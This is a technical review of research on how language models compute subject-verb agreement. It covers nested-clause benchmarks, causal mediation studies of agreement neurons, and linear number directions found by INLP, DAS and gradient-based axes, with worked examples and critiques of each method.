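The transformers thus fail on the same verb as the LSTM, but perhaps for a different reason. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", both "keys" and "cabinets" favor the wrong verb, "hold". The LSTM explanation attributes the error to the first noun, but a model that matched the inner verb to the nearest noun would make the same error. Such a model would also get the inner verb right in "The keys that the man holds", as GPT-2 does. Comparing the first example with "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds", where only "keys" is plural, helps to separate the two explanations. English models of both types also made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones, which may be why GPT-2 did not fall below chance when singular and plural were swapped.

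### Instructions, practice and a fair comparison

Andrew Lampinen objected to the comparison between models and people because the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had not. In the Italian experiment, the students knew that they were looking for violations. They practised on 40 sentences at the start of each session and saw on a screen after every trial whether they had been right. The models only received the beginning of a sentence and had to continue it. Lampinen proposes giving models comparable examples before testing them.

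Given this objection, the below-chance scores show only which verb GPT-2 assigns the higher probability when it processes a nested sentence without preparation, and the model may be capable of more. The students' scores average over hundreds of trials with feedback, so they do not show how well people do on their first few nested sentences. The objection does not affect the evidence about unit 815, which comes from the LSTM's activations.

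Examples could improve a model's performance without making it process nested clauses recursively. Every long nested sentence in these experiments has three nouns followed by two verbs, and the first verb always agrees with the second noun. A model could learn that rule from a few examples, and a student could learn it from practice. Matching the conditions for models and people makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether either uses a general procedure. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that a truly recursive mechanism would work the same way at every level of nesting, and testing that requires more deeply nested sentences.

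### Deeper nesting in larger models

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a test built from 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses. One sentence with two nested clauses is "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". Half of the sentences describe plausible events. The other half give each noun a verb that suits a different noun, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

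The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all of which now have newer versions. Their average accuracy fell from about 80% at level 1 to between 24% and 52% at level 6. These averages include difficult questions about causes and consequences, on which Claude scored only 44.5% even for plausible sentences at level 1. The easiest questions, such as "What did the dog do?" and "Who startled the dog?", are closer to subject-verb agreement because they mainly require matching nouns to verbs. The table gives Claude's percentage accuracy on these easiest questions with and without extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

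| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with thinking | Implausible, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 99.5 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Madhusudan and colleagues interpret the growing gap between plausible and implausible sentences as a shift from analysing structure to relying on associations between words. Claude's scores suggest that it relies on such associations, but they don't show that it abandons structure. A sentence with six nested clauses has seven verbs, so picking one at random would be right about 14% of the time, well below Claude's 43%. The plausible and implausible sentences also contain different nouns and verbs, so the gap may partly reflect differences in wording.

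The study provides little evidence about how people compare with models. Only 24 volunteers took part, and each read one sentence. Their accuracy on plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at levels 1 to 4, with each figure based on 18 answers.

CenterBench also does not test agreement, because its verbs are in the past tense, and English past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" have the same form in the singular and plural. The same is true of the double centre-embeddings in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), such as "The sculptor that the model that the photographer interviewed inspired rested". A model could produce every verb form correctly and still misidentify who inspired whom.

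In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, Wang measured probabilities instead of asking the models questions. GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2 assigned different surprisal (negative log-probability) to grammatical and ungrammatical centre-embedded sentences, but did not separate them as sharply as native speakers did. Surprisal is continuous and also depends on how common the words are, so the lack of a sharp division is weak evidence that the models lack the rule.

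Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker's grammar allows, from performance, what the speaker manages with limited time and memory. People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but many linguists hold that the grammar allows it and that memory is the obstacle. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that current models show no such distinction, because there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how they handle centre-embedding. Claude's results are evidence against this. When Claude used extended thinking, which gave it room to write out its reasoning, its accuracy on implausible level 6 sentences rose from 43.0% to 91.9%. It may have used a different procedure, such as listing the nouns and pairing them with the verbs in reverse order, much as a person might with pen and paper.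 But on medium-difficulty questions about implausible level 1 sentences, extended thinking lowered Claude's accuracy from 95.0% to 82.5%.

These results on transformers are all behavioural. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) measures the intrinsic dimension of models' internal activations on pairs of sentences with the same words in a centre-embedded and a simpler order. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of activation vectors. It can show whether a model represents the two orders differently, but it does not identify the components that match each verb to its subject. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers it premature to dismiss models as evidence about competence, and recommends controlled training and causal interventions. With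 such an intervention on nested sentences, researchers could change only the number of the inner subject and trace how the change reaches each of the two verbs.

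## Finding agreement neurons in transformers by causal mediation

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on health and an indirect one through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) brought the method to language models to study gender bias, treating a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate step. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Mueller et al., 2021) then applied it to number agreement.

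### Total and indirect effects

Take the prompt *u* = "The key to the cabinets". The analysis starts from the ratio of the wrong verb's probability to the right verb's:

*y*(*u*) = P(are | *u*) / P(is | *u*).

A ratio below 1 means that the model gets the item right. The procedure has three steps, shown here with made-up probabilities:

1. Run the model on the original prompt. If P(is) = 0.08 and P(are) = 0.02, then *y* = 0.25.
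2. Change the subject to "keys" and compute the same ratio, with "are" still on top. If P(are) = 0.10 and P(is) = 0.01, then *y* = 10. The total effect is 10/0.25 − 1 = 39.
3. Return to the original prompt, but give one neuron *z* the value it had in step 2, and let the rest of the model respond. If P(are) = 0.03 and P(is) = 0.06, then *y* = 0.5. The neuron's indirect effect is 0.5/0.25 − 1 = 1.

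Averaged over many prompts and verbs (written E), the two effects are

Total effect = E[*y*(*u* with the other subject) / *y*(*u*) − 1]

Indirect effect of *z* = E[*y*(*u* with *z* from the other subject) / *y*(*u*) − 1].

An indirect effect of 0 means that the neuron makes no difference, and a negative effect means that the swap favors the original verb. Step 3 is activation patching, with the result expressed as a ratio. An indirect effect of 1 is less negligible than it looks next to a total effect of 39, because ratios multiply. The new subject multiplied *y* by 40 and the neuron multiplied it by 2, so five or six such neurons could account for the whole change if they acted independently.

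The total effect doesn't measure accuracy, because a general bias towards one verb form cancels out. In the example, the odds in favor of the right verb are 4 to 1 for "key" and 10 to 1 for "keys", so the total effect is 4 × 10 − 1 = 39. If P(are) were five times as high in both prompts, the model would get "The key to the cabinets" wrong, but the total effect would still be 39.

### GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet

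Finlayson and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2, with 6 to 48 layers, along with Transformer-XL and XLNet, which learns to predict a sentence's words in many orders. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. They use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the vector at a token's position in a given layer, not an MLP neuron. GPT-2 Small has 768 of these per layer.

The table shows the results for GPT-2. Layer 0 is the word embedding, the vector that represents a word before the model processes it.

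| Between subject and verb | Example | Total effect | Layers with the largest indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The *athlete confuses* | 1,000 to 5,000 | Rising to the top layers |
| Nothing, inside a relative clause | The friend that the *lawyers like* | 1,000 to 5,000 | Rising to the top layers |
| One adverb | The *kids* gently *admire* | Higher | Layer 0 and upper-middle |
| Two adverbs | The *father* openly and deliberately *avoids* | Higher | Layer 0 and upper-middle |
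| Prepositional phrase | The *mother* behind the cars *approves* | Lower | Layer 0 and upper-middle |
| Relative clause | The *farmer* that the parents love *confuses* | Lower | Layer 0 and upper-middle |

Two adverbs put as many words between subject and verb as a short prepositional phrase does, so distance alone can't explain the lower total effects. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an adverb signals to the model that a verb is coming. In support, they found that adding adverbs raised the probability of both verb forms, but more so for the correct form.

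Larger models did not have larger total effects, although earlier behavioural studies had found that they choose the right verb more often. However, total effects were compared using an average of ratios, which a few extreme prompts can dominate. If 99 prompts had a total effect of 10 and one had 100,000, the average would be about 1,000. In larger models, the largest indirect effect of any neuron in each layer was smaller, and the peaks were spread over more layers. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that small models concentrate agreement in fewer, stronger neurons.

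They also looked at singular and plural subjects separately in GPT-2 Medium. The odds in favor of the right verb were higher for plural subjects in every structure, whether the attractor was singular or plural. The LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues studied had the opposite bias, towards the singular.

To see whether different structures use the same neurons, Finlayson and colleagues took the 5% of neurons with the largest indirect effects in each layer and counted how many each pair of structures shared. They compared these overlaps with a similarity score based on features such as the distance between subject and verb and the presence of a relative clause. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, more similar structures generally shared more neurons. The overlaps matched the score best in this layer, so the result overstates the fit for the model as a whole. In Transformer-XL, whether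 the attractor was singular or plural affected the overlap more than the kind of phrase that contained it.

The same study found no consistent pattern for attention heads. This is surprising, since some head must carry the number of "kids" to the position of "gently". The type of intervention may explain this. Vig and colleagues had changed a head's attention weights, which determine how much it copies from each position. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, they could easily have missed the relevant heads, because a head may attend equally to "kid" and "kids" but copy different information from them.

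### One mechanism or two

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two agreement mechanisms, one of which is active only when the verb directly follows its subject. When even a single adverb separates the two, the indirect effects follow a different pattern across layers. XLNet has a similar pattern for all structures, with indirect effects that approach zero in the last layer, which Finlayson and colleagues take as evidence of a single mechanism.

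A simpler explanation for GPT-2 is that a single mechanism could produce both patterns because of where the intervention was made. Vig and colleagues replaced a neuron's value only at the word they had changed, and Finlayson and colleagues followed their approach. After "The athlete", GPT-2 predicts the verb from the vector at "athlete", so a change there affects the prediction even in the top layer. After "The kids gently", it predicts the verb from the vector at "gently". Once attention heads have copied the number of "kids" to that position, a change at "kids" comes too late to affect the prediction. In the last layer such a change cannot have an effect, and the measured effect is zero. XLNet predicts a word at the word's own position rather than at the one before it, which may be why it shows only one pattern.

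However, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) found two patterns in BERT models as well, in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. BERT also predicts a hidden word at that word's position, so position can't be the whole explanation there. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether the models have two mechanisms or one whose result they use in different ways.

### Agreement neurons across languages

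Mueller and colleagues translated the English prompts into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They compared two multilingual models, XGLM and multilingual BERT (mBERT), with a BERT-type model for each language. Like GPT-2, XGLM is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each word from the preceding ones, while mBERT is a masked model like BERT.

For each structure and language, Mueller and colleagues took the 30 neurons with the largest indirect effects and counted how many were shared. In English, some of these neurons were the same across structures in both multilingual models. To test whether the neurons respond to any familiar word combination, they ran one control with common pairs such as "police officer" and another with plausible descriptions such as "red apple". Almost none of the agreement neurons were among the top neurons for either control. The overlap was somewhat lower when they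 replaced the nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, so some of these neurons may depend on particular words.

In XGLM, languages shared more agreement neurons than expected by chance for every pair of structures. Neurons shared by English and French were no more likely to be used for the same structure in both languages than for different structures, which suggests that these neurons are fairly general. Still, most agreement neurons in XGLM were specific to one language. In mBERT, the overlap between languages was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other sentences in which words separate the subject from the verb.

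Mueller and colleagues describe this as a difference between autoregressive and masked models. But they tested only one multilingual model of each type, and XGLM has about five times as many parameters as mBERT and was trained on different data, so the training objective may not be the cause.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared 57 languages and found that languages with more similar structures share more units for subject-verb agreement. They selected the units whose activation differs most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so the overlap shows that the same units respond in both languages, but not that the model relies on them in both.

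### What single-neuron effects miss

Suppose two neurons both indicate a plural subject, and a later component responds if either of them does. In "The keys to the cabinet", giving one neuron its singular value changes nothing, because the other still indicates a plural. Each neuron therefore has an indirect effect of zero when tested alone, although together they determine the verb. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and recommends testing in both directions. In "The key to the cabinet", giving either neuron its plural value would activate the later component and reveal the neuron's role. Mueller adds that nobody had demonstrated this kind of redundancy in a large language model. When several components affect the same output, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

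There is better evidence that backup components compensate when others are removed, at least for attention heads. Testing heads one at a time reveals the main head but not its backup, so researchers have to remove the main head and search again.

Selecting the neurons with the largest indirect effects can also miss the early steps of a computation. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder didn't save his life. Similarly, a neuron can strongly affect a second neuron that strongly affects the verb, yet have little effect on the verb itself because it also triggers something that cancels the change.

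Even a top-ranked neuron at the position of "keys" may only encode that "keys" is a plural noun, which doesn't require any syntax. The syntactic part of the task is making the verb agree with "keys" rather than "cabinet", and the neuron's indirect effect does not show how the model does that.

### Intervening on groups of neurons

Mueller and colleagues partly addressed these problems by swapping many neurons at once. They started with the highest-ranked 1% (0.5% in GPT-2 and XGLM) and added batches of the same size until they had swapped every neuron, which has the same effect as changing the subject. The table gives their results for simple English sentences.

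| Share of neurons swapped | BERT | mBERT | XGLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To match the total effect | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 17.5% |
| At the largest effect | 5.8% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 25.0% |

In the masked models, the first batch was enough. But their total effects are often about a hundred times smaller than in the autoregressive models, so the first row is not a fair comparison. In all four models, the effect peaked and then declined as more neurons were added. For simple sentences in mBERT, it reached about 340 and then fell to a total effect near 0. Mueller and colleagues infer that many neurons weakly oppose the right verb, and that behavioral tests therefore underestimate how sensitive masked models are to syntax. Alternatively, swapping only the neurons that favor one verb may create a state that no real sentence would produce and that inevitably exaggerates the effect.

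This procedure still selects neurons by their individual effects. Testing all combinations is impossible in practice, since even the 1,300 units of Gulordava's LSTM form more than 100 billion groups of four. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, instead trained a mask that determines which of that LSTM's units to replace and with what values. Training rewards changing the verb and penalises replacing more units or altering the model's other predictions. Replacing about five units at the subject reversed the LSTM's choice of verb in 88.8% of cases.

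When De Cao and colleagues replaced the values at every word, they needed only three or four units. The mask included unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them, which supports the earlier ablation results. It also always included units 79 and 498, which the single-ablation search had not identified. Because the replacement values are learned, the results show that these units can control the verb, but not that they normally do.

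Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested groups of units in their seven transformers by zeroing the most responsive 1% for each set of sentence pairs in BLiMP. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 when they zeroed random units. The average drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.91 in Gemma-3-4B. A small drop could mean that other units compensate, or that the method selected the wrong ones.

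*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* measures two properties of a group that help to distinguish such cases. Let *G* be the average log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. Then

Necessity = (*G* − *G* with the group at its average values) / *G*

Sufficiency = (*G* − *G* with the group's values from the other subject) / (*G* − *G* for the other subject).

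In the worked example, *G* is log 4 = 1.39 for "key", −log 10 = −2.30 for "keys", and log 2 = 0.69 after the neuron swap. The neuron's sufficiency is therefore 0.69/3.69, or about 19%, which is easier to interpret than an indirect effect of 1 out of 39. A group with high sufficiency but low necessity can change the verb, but the model also works without it, which suggests a backup elsewhere in the model.

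Besides ranking neurons, the study traces where each neuron's effect goes. It swaps a neuron's value once, then swaps it again while keeping what a particular attention head copies from that position fixed at its original value. Any part of the effect that disappears the second time must have passed through that head. In Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the agreement signal.

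## Grammatical number as a direction in activation space

The neurons in the previous section are single coordinates of a model's vectors, but there is no particular reason for a model to store number in one coordinate. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) illustrates this with a model whose vectors have three coordinates. The model could store "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). It could also use three vectors with no zeros and behave identically, as long as no nonlinear function acts on the separate coordinates. With those vectors, a search through single neurons would find several weak number neurons and no strong one.

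Researchers look for directions, which are fixed combinations of all the activation coordinates. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models store properties such as number along these directions. The one or few directions along which singular and plural differ form the number subspace.

### Removing or reversing a direction

Let **b** be a direction of length 1 and **h** an activation vector. The coordinate of **h** along **b** is the dot product λ = **h** · **b**. For a number subspace with *k* perpendicular directions, the intervention is

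**h′** = **h** − α (λ₁**b**₁ + … + λₖ**b**ₖ),

where α sets its strength. Take one direction, **b** = (0.6, 0.8), and **h** = (2, 1). Then λ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

- With α = 1, **h′** = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its coordinate along **b** is 0, so it has no number signal.
- With α = 2, **h′** = (2, 1) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2). Its coordinate is −2, so a signal for singular has become an equally strong signal for plural.

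The intervention multiplies each coordinate by 1 − α. With α = 5, the coordinate in the example becomes −8, four times as far from zero as before.

### Iterative nullspace projection

The usual way to find the directions is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove gender from word vectors. For number, it works as follows:

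1. Collect activation vectors from singular and plural subjects, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart.
2. Scale the classifier's weights to length 1 and use the result as **b**₁.
3. Remove **b**₁ from every vector, using α = 1. The classifier can no longer tell the two groups apart.
4. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors. If it does better than guessing, its weights give **b**₂, which is perpendicular to **b**₁. Remove that too, and continue until no classifier does better than guessing.

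Several rounds are necessary because more than one direction may partly separate the groups. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to gender, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

The number of rounds is also a poor measure of how many directions a model needs. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages removed linear information about gender about as well as the 35 rounds did. A trained classifier's weights don't have to point along that difference, so each round may remove only part of it.

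### Number that BERT encodes and number that it uses

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues call an encoding of number spurious if a probe can find it but the model doesn't use it, and functional if the model does use it. To tell the two apart, they used INLP to erase number from one word's representation in one layer of BERT and measured how well BERT chose the hidden verb in the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

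| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |

A linear probe can read the subject's number from the subject's vector almost perfectly in every layer. But from layer 9 on, erasing number there has no effect, so by then the model no longer uses the encoding at the subject. As a control, Lasri and colleagues removed equal numbers of random directions, which lowered performance by at most 6 points in layer 0 and at most 1 point in any later layer. The drops in the table therefore come from losing number rather than from losing dimensions in general, even though INLP removed between 17 and 70 directions at the subject.

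BERT also encodes the number of nouns and verbs differently. Erasing the noun directions at the hidden verb, or the verb directions at the noun, did little harm. In the first six layers, the classifiers for nouns and verbs pointed in roughly opposite directions, and in later layers they were mostly perpendicular. Lasri and colleagues suggest that the opposition arises because some words, such as "hit", can be either singular nouns or plural verbs. A single classifier trained on both nouns and verbs was perfectly accurate, yet erasing its directions had little effect at the hidden verb, which shows that even a perfect probe can miss the directions that a model uses.

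In layers 7 and 8, erasing number at either position lowers accuracy by less than 10 points. By then, BERT may encode number at both positions, so that either copy is enough, or it may encode it at other words. Lasri and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation by blocking attention. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they stopped the hidden verb from attending to the subject in layers 6 to 10, and by about 40 when they stopped every word from attending to the subject in layers 2 to 8. Much of the information must therefore reach the verb through the words around it.

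### Reversing the choice of verb

Erasing number can at best reduce a model to guessing, but if a direction encodes number, reversing it should make the model choose the wrong verb. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this on BERT with sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy", where the main verb is hidden. They used INLP to find eight directions in the vectors of main subjects, then applied the intervention with α = 5.

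BERT chose the right verb in 91.7% of the sentences before the intervention. When Hao and Linzen changed the vectors of all words in layer 8, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6%. For comparison, they cite an earlier intervention on BERT's representations of relative clauses that changed accuracy by at most 35 percentage points. The result also held in 25 BERT models trained from different random starting weights. However, setting α = 5 reverses the number signal and also makes it four times as strong. Weaker settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

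Changing only the subject's vector in layer 8 lowered accuracy to 57.5%, so most of the reversal depended on other words. Hao and Linzen explain this by separating two kinds of sentence:

- In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the main subject is singular. Changing that one vector in any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero.
- In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also agrees with "author" and is a redundant cue. Changing the subject's vector had no effect, and neither did changing the vectors of both "author" and "admires".

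They conclude that a redundant cue leads BERT to spread the subject's number over several positions. This fits the attention results of Lasri and colleagues, but the double intervention may have failed for another reason. The eight directions came from nouns, and BERT encodes verb number along other directions, so the intervention may have left much of the number information in "admires" intact.

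In layers 10 to 12, directions found at the subject had no effect on the verb, but those found at the hidden verb did affect it. Using the latter at the hidden verb in layer 12 lowered accuracy to 7.6%. The results of both studies therefore indicate that BERT relies first on number at the subject and later on number at the verb.

Hao and Linzen also checked whether the subspace contains anything besides number. They applied the intervention to all words other than nouns and verbs and measured BERT's perplexity, which rises as its predictions of those words get worse. Perplexity did not increase, whereas the same intervention along eight random directions multiplied it by 52.8 on average. The check is less demanding than it looks, because if a word such as "happy" has coordinates close to zero in the number subspace, multiplying them by −4 hardly changes its vector. A harder test would be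 whether "author" keeps its meaning after the intervention, but the check leaves out nouns.

### Swapping values and distributed alignment search

Reversing a coordinate assumes that singular and plural lie on opposite sides of zero. Suppose instead that plural subjects have a coordinate of 3 and singular subjects a coordinate of 0. With α = 2, the reversal would move a plural to −3, a value that no real sentence produces, and leave a singular at 0. Linguists call such an arrangement privative because one value is marked and the other is the absence of that mark. Solinsky and Pakhomov found signs of it in Pythia-70m, where plural features controlled the verb better than singular features did. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results. In BERT, the successful reversal suggests that singular and plural do lie on opposite sides of zero.

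An interchange avoids this assumption by taking the new value from a real sentence. If **h** comes from a sentence with a singular subject and **s** from the same sentence with a plural one, then

**h′** = **h** + (**s** · **b** − **h** · **b**) **b**.

With **h** = (2, 1) as before and **s** = (−3, 1), the coordinates along **b** are 2 and −1. Replacing **h**'s coordinate with **s**'s gives (2, 1) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4), whose coordinate along **b** is −1. The component of **h** perpendicular to **b** is unchanged.

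Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses this swap to find the direction. It starts with a random **b**, swaps the coordinate in many pairs of sentences, and measures the probability of the other sentence's verb. It then adjusts **b** to raise that probability, keeping the model's weights fixed. A probe, by contrast, learns from the labels "singular" and "plural", without using any information about what the model does with the vector.

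Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared DAS with six other ways of choosing a single direction. They used 29 English tasks, including subject-verb agreement and several other dependencies, and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each method received 400 examples per task, and the researchers tested it on 100 others. They swapped the coordinate at one position in one layer and measured

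effect = log [P(right verb) / P(wrong verb)] before the swap − log [P(right verb) / P(wrong verb)] after it.

An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 3 means the odds moved about 20-fold towards the other sentence's verb. The score for a task is the average, over all layers, of the effect at the best position in each layer.

A method that learns from the model's output may succeed by forcing the model to give a particular answer. To test for this, Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct continuations with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". They define selectivity as the effect on the real task minus the effect on this control. The table gives averages over all tasks for Pythia-1b.

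| Method | How it chooses the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Trained to change the output | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | Weights of a trained classifier | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | Average of one group minus the other | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| *k*-means | Difference between two clusters found without labels | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Principal component analysis | Direction of greatest variation | 2.07 | 1.78 |
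| Linear discriminant analysis | Difference of means, adjusted for variation within groups | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random | None | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but the probe is more selective. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, even the difference of means is more selective than DAS (2.85 against 2.48). A large effect under DAS is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses the direction, especially since DAS also finds effects in untrained models.

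The failure of linear discriminant analysis is surprising because the method is designed to separate groups. A likely reason is that it favours directions along which vectors within a group vary little. These directions can work well for classification, but if the two groups also lie close together along them, a swap barely moves the vector.

### One axis in six models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, a single-author preprint, extends the search to larger models. It reports that a single axis controls agreement in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, LLaMA-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. The prompts are 1,200 phrases such as "The key to the cabinets", half of them with a singular subject and all of them with an attractor. Half of the prompts served to find the axis, in three steps:

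1. Record the vector at the last word in a given layer, and subtract the average over all prompts.
2. Compute how a small change in each coordinate would affect the margin, which is the sum of the logits of "are" and "were" minus the sum of those of "is" and "was". These rates of change form the gradient.
3. Multiply every prompt's vector by every prompt's gradient, and use singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into independent patterns, to find the direction that accounts for most of the result.

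A direction scores high only if it both varies between prompts and affects the margin. In five of the models, the first direction's score (its squared singular value) was between 40 and 531 times the second's, so Schiffman kept only the first.

The next step was to intervene on the axis in the layer where flipping it had the largest effect. Flipping uses the earlier formula with one direction and α = 2, but measures the coordinate from the average prompt rather than zero, so it works even if number is privative, as long as the average is midway between singular and plural. Each score below is the probability that a plural prompt has a higher margin than a singular one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.

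| Model | Layer | Intact | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.934 | 0.997 | 0.217 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.921 | 0.975 | 0.244 | 0.021 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.886 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
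| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.213 | 0.076 |

These scores compare prompts with one another, not the two verbs after one prompt, so LLaMA's score of 0.808 doesn't mean it chooses the wrong verb in a fifth of cases. Some prompts are also deliberately ungrammatical, such as "There key near the boxes".

Removing the axis lowers the scores well below 0.5, the chance level expected if all information about number were lost. The attractors probably explain this, since any trace of "cabinets" that survives the removal favours the wrong verb. This would also explain why every model's score rises when only the axis remains, since keeping only the axis would remove the attractor's influence.

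Schiffman also intervened on the axis while the models wrote text. At each step, the program checked whether a form of "be" was likely to come next and, if so, changed the coordinate just enough to reverse which form, singular or plural, was more likely. GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the American Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal, that they is endowed by their Creator". LLaMA wrote "artificial intelligence have", an error in a verb that Schiffman had not used to find the axis. These passages were selected, so they don't show how often the method produces such errors.

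### Whether the axis is more than the readout

Each logit is the dot product of the final vector and a word's output vector **u**, so the margin between plural and singular verbs is the dot product of the final vector and **w** = **u**_are + **u**_were − **u**_is − **u**_was, the readout direction. Moving the final vector along **w** therefore changes the verb by arithmetic alone, and the same method works for "dog" and "give". Schiffman derived an axis from verb logits and tested it on the same logits in the last layers, so that axis could be little more than **w**.

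GPT-2 Large is the clearest case. Its axis comes from the final vector, where every prompt has the same gradient, **w**. There can then be only one direction, so finding a single axis in this model says nothing about how it represents number. But the axis is still not **w** itself. With **h**ᵢ for the vector of prompt *i* minus the average, the method gives

axis ∝ Σᵢ (**h**ᵢ · **w**) **h**ᵢ,

a sum of the prompts' vectors weighted by their effect on the margin. Suppose that plural prompts have the vector (1, 1), singular prompts (−1, −1), and **w** = (1, 0). The sum is 1 × (1, 1) − 1 × (−1, −1) = (2, 2) for one prompt of each kind, so the axis is the diagonal. Removing **w** leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which still differ in number. Removing the diagonal leaves (0, 0) for both.

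The experiments show the same difference between the axis and the readout direction. On prompts in which the subject and attractor varied independently, keeping only the axis preserved agreement, and removing it destroyed agreement. Keeping only the readout direction also preserved agreement, but removing that direction did not destroy agreement. The axis was also close to the average plural vector minus the average singular vector (cosine 0.92, where 1 means the same direction), which depends only on the subject's number and not on any logits. The axis therefore captures how the vectors differ between singular and plural subjects, not just how the model scores four verbs.

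The evidence that the axis represents number in general is weaker. All four verbs are forms of "be", and Solinsky and Pakhomov warn that tests with a single pair such as "is" and "are" mix number with other properties, including the progressive in "is running". LLaMA's error with "have" is some evidence against this worry, but the program intervened only where a form of "be" was also likely. A better test would be to find the axis with "is" and "are" and then measure its effect on pairs such as "runs" and "run".

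Schiffman also argues that the models share this axis, because the prompts' coordinates on it correlate between models, at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 for other pairs. Much of this correlation is expected, since any two axes that separate the same singular and plural prompts will correlate. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effects of subject and attractor number, which suggests that the same prompts are also hard for different models.

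In all six models, the axis lies in the last layers at the last word. By then, attention heads have already brought number information from earlier words, and the model has largely determined whether the verb should agree with "key" or "cabinets". The axis encodes the result, so flipping it cannot show how the model identified the subject. The encoding at BERT's masked verb from layer 9 on is similar. The weak effects that Schiffman found in early layers don't show that number is missing there, because the intervention changed only the activations at the last word, and the number of "key" may not have reached that position yet.

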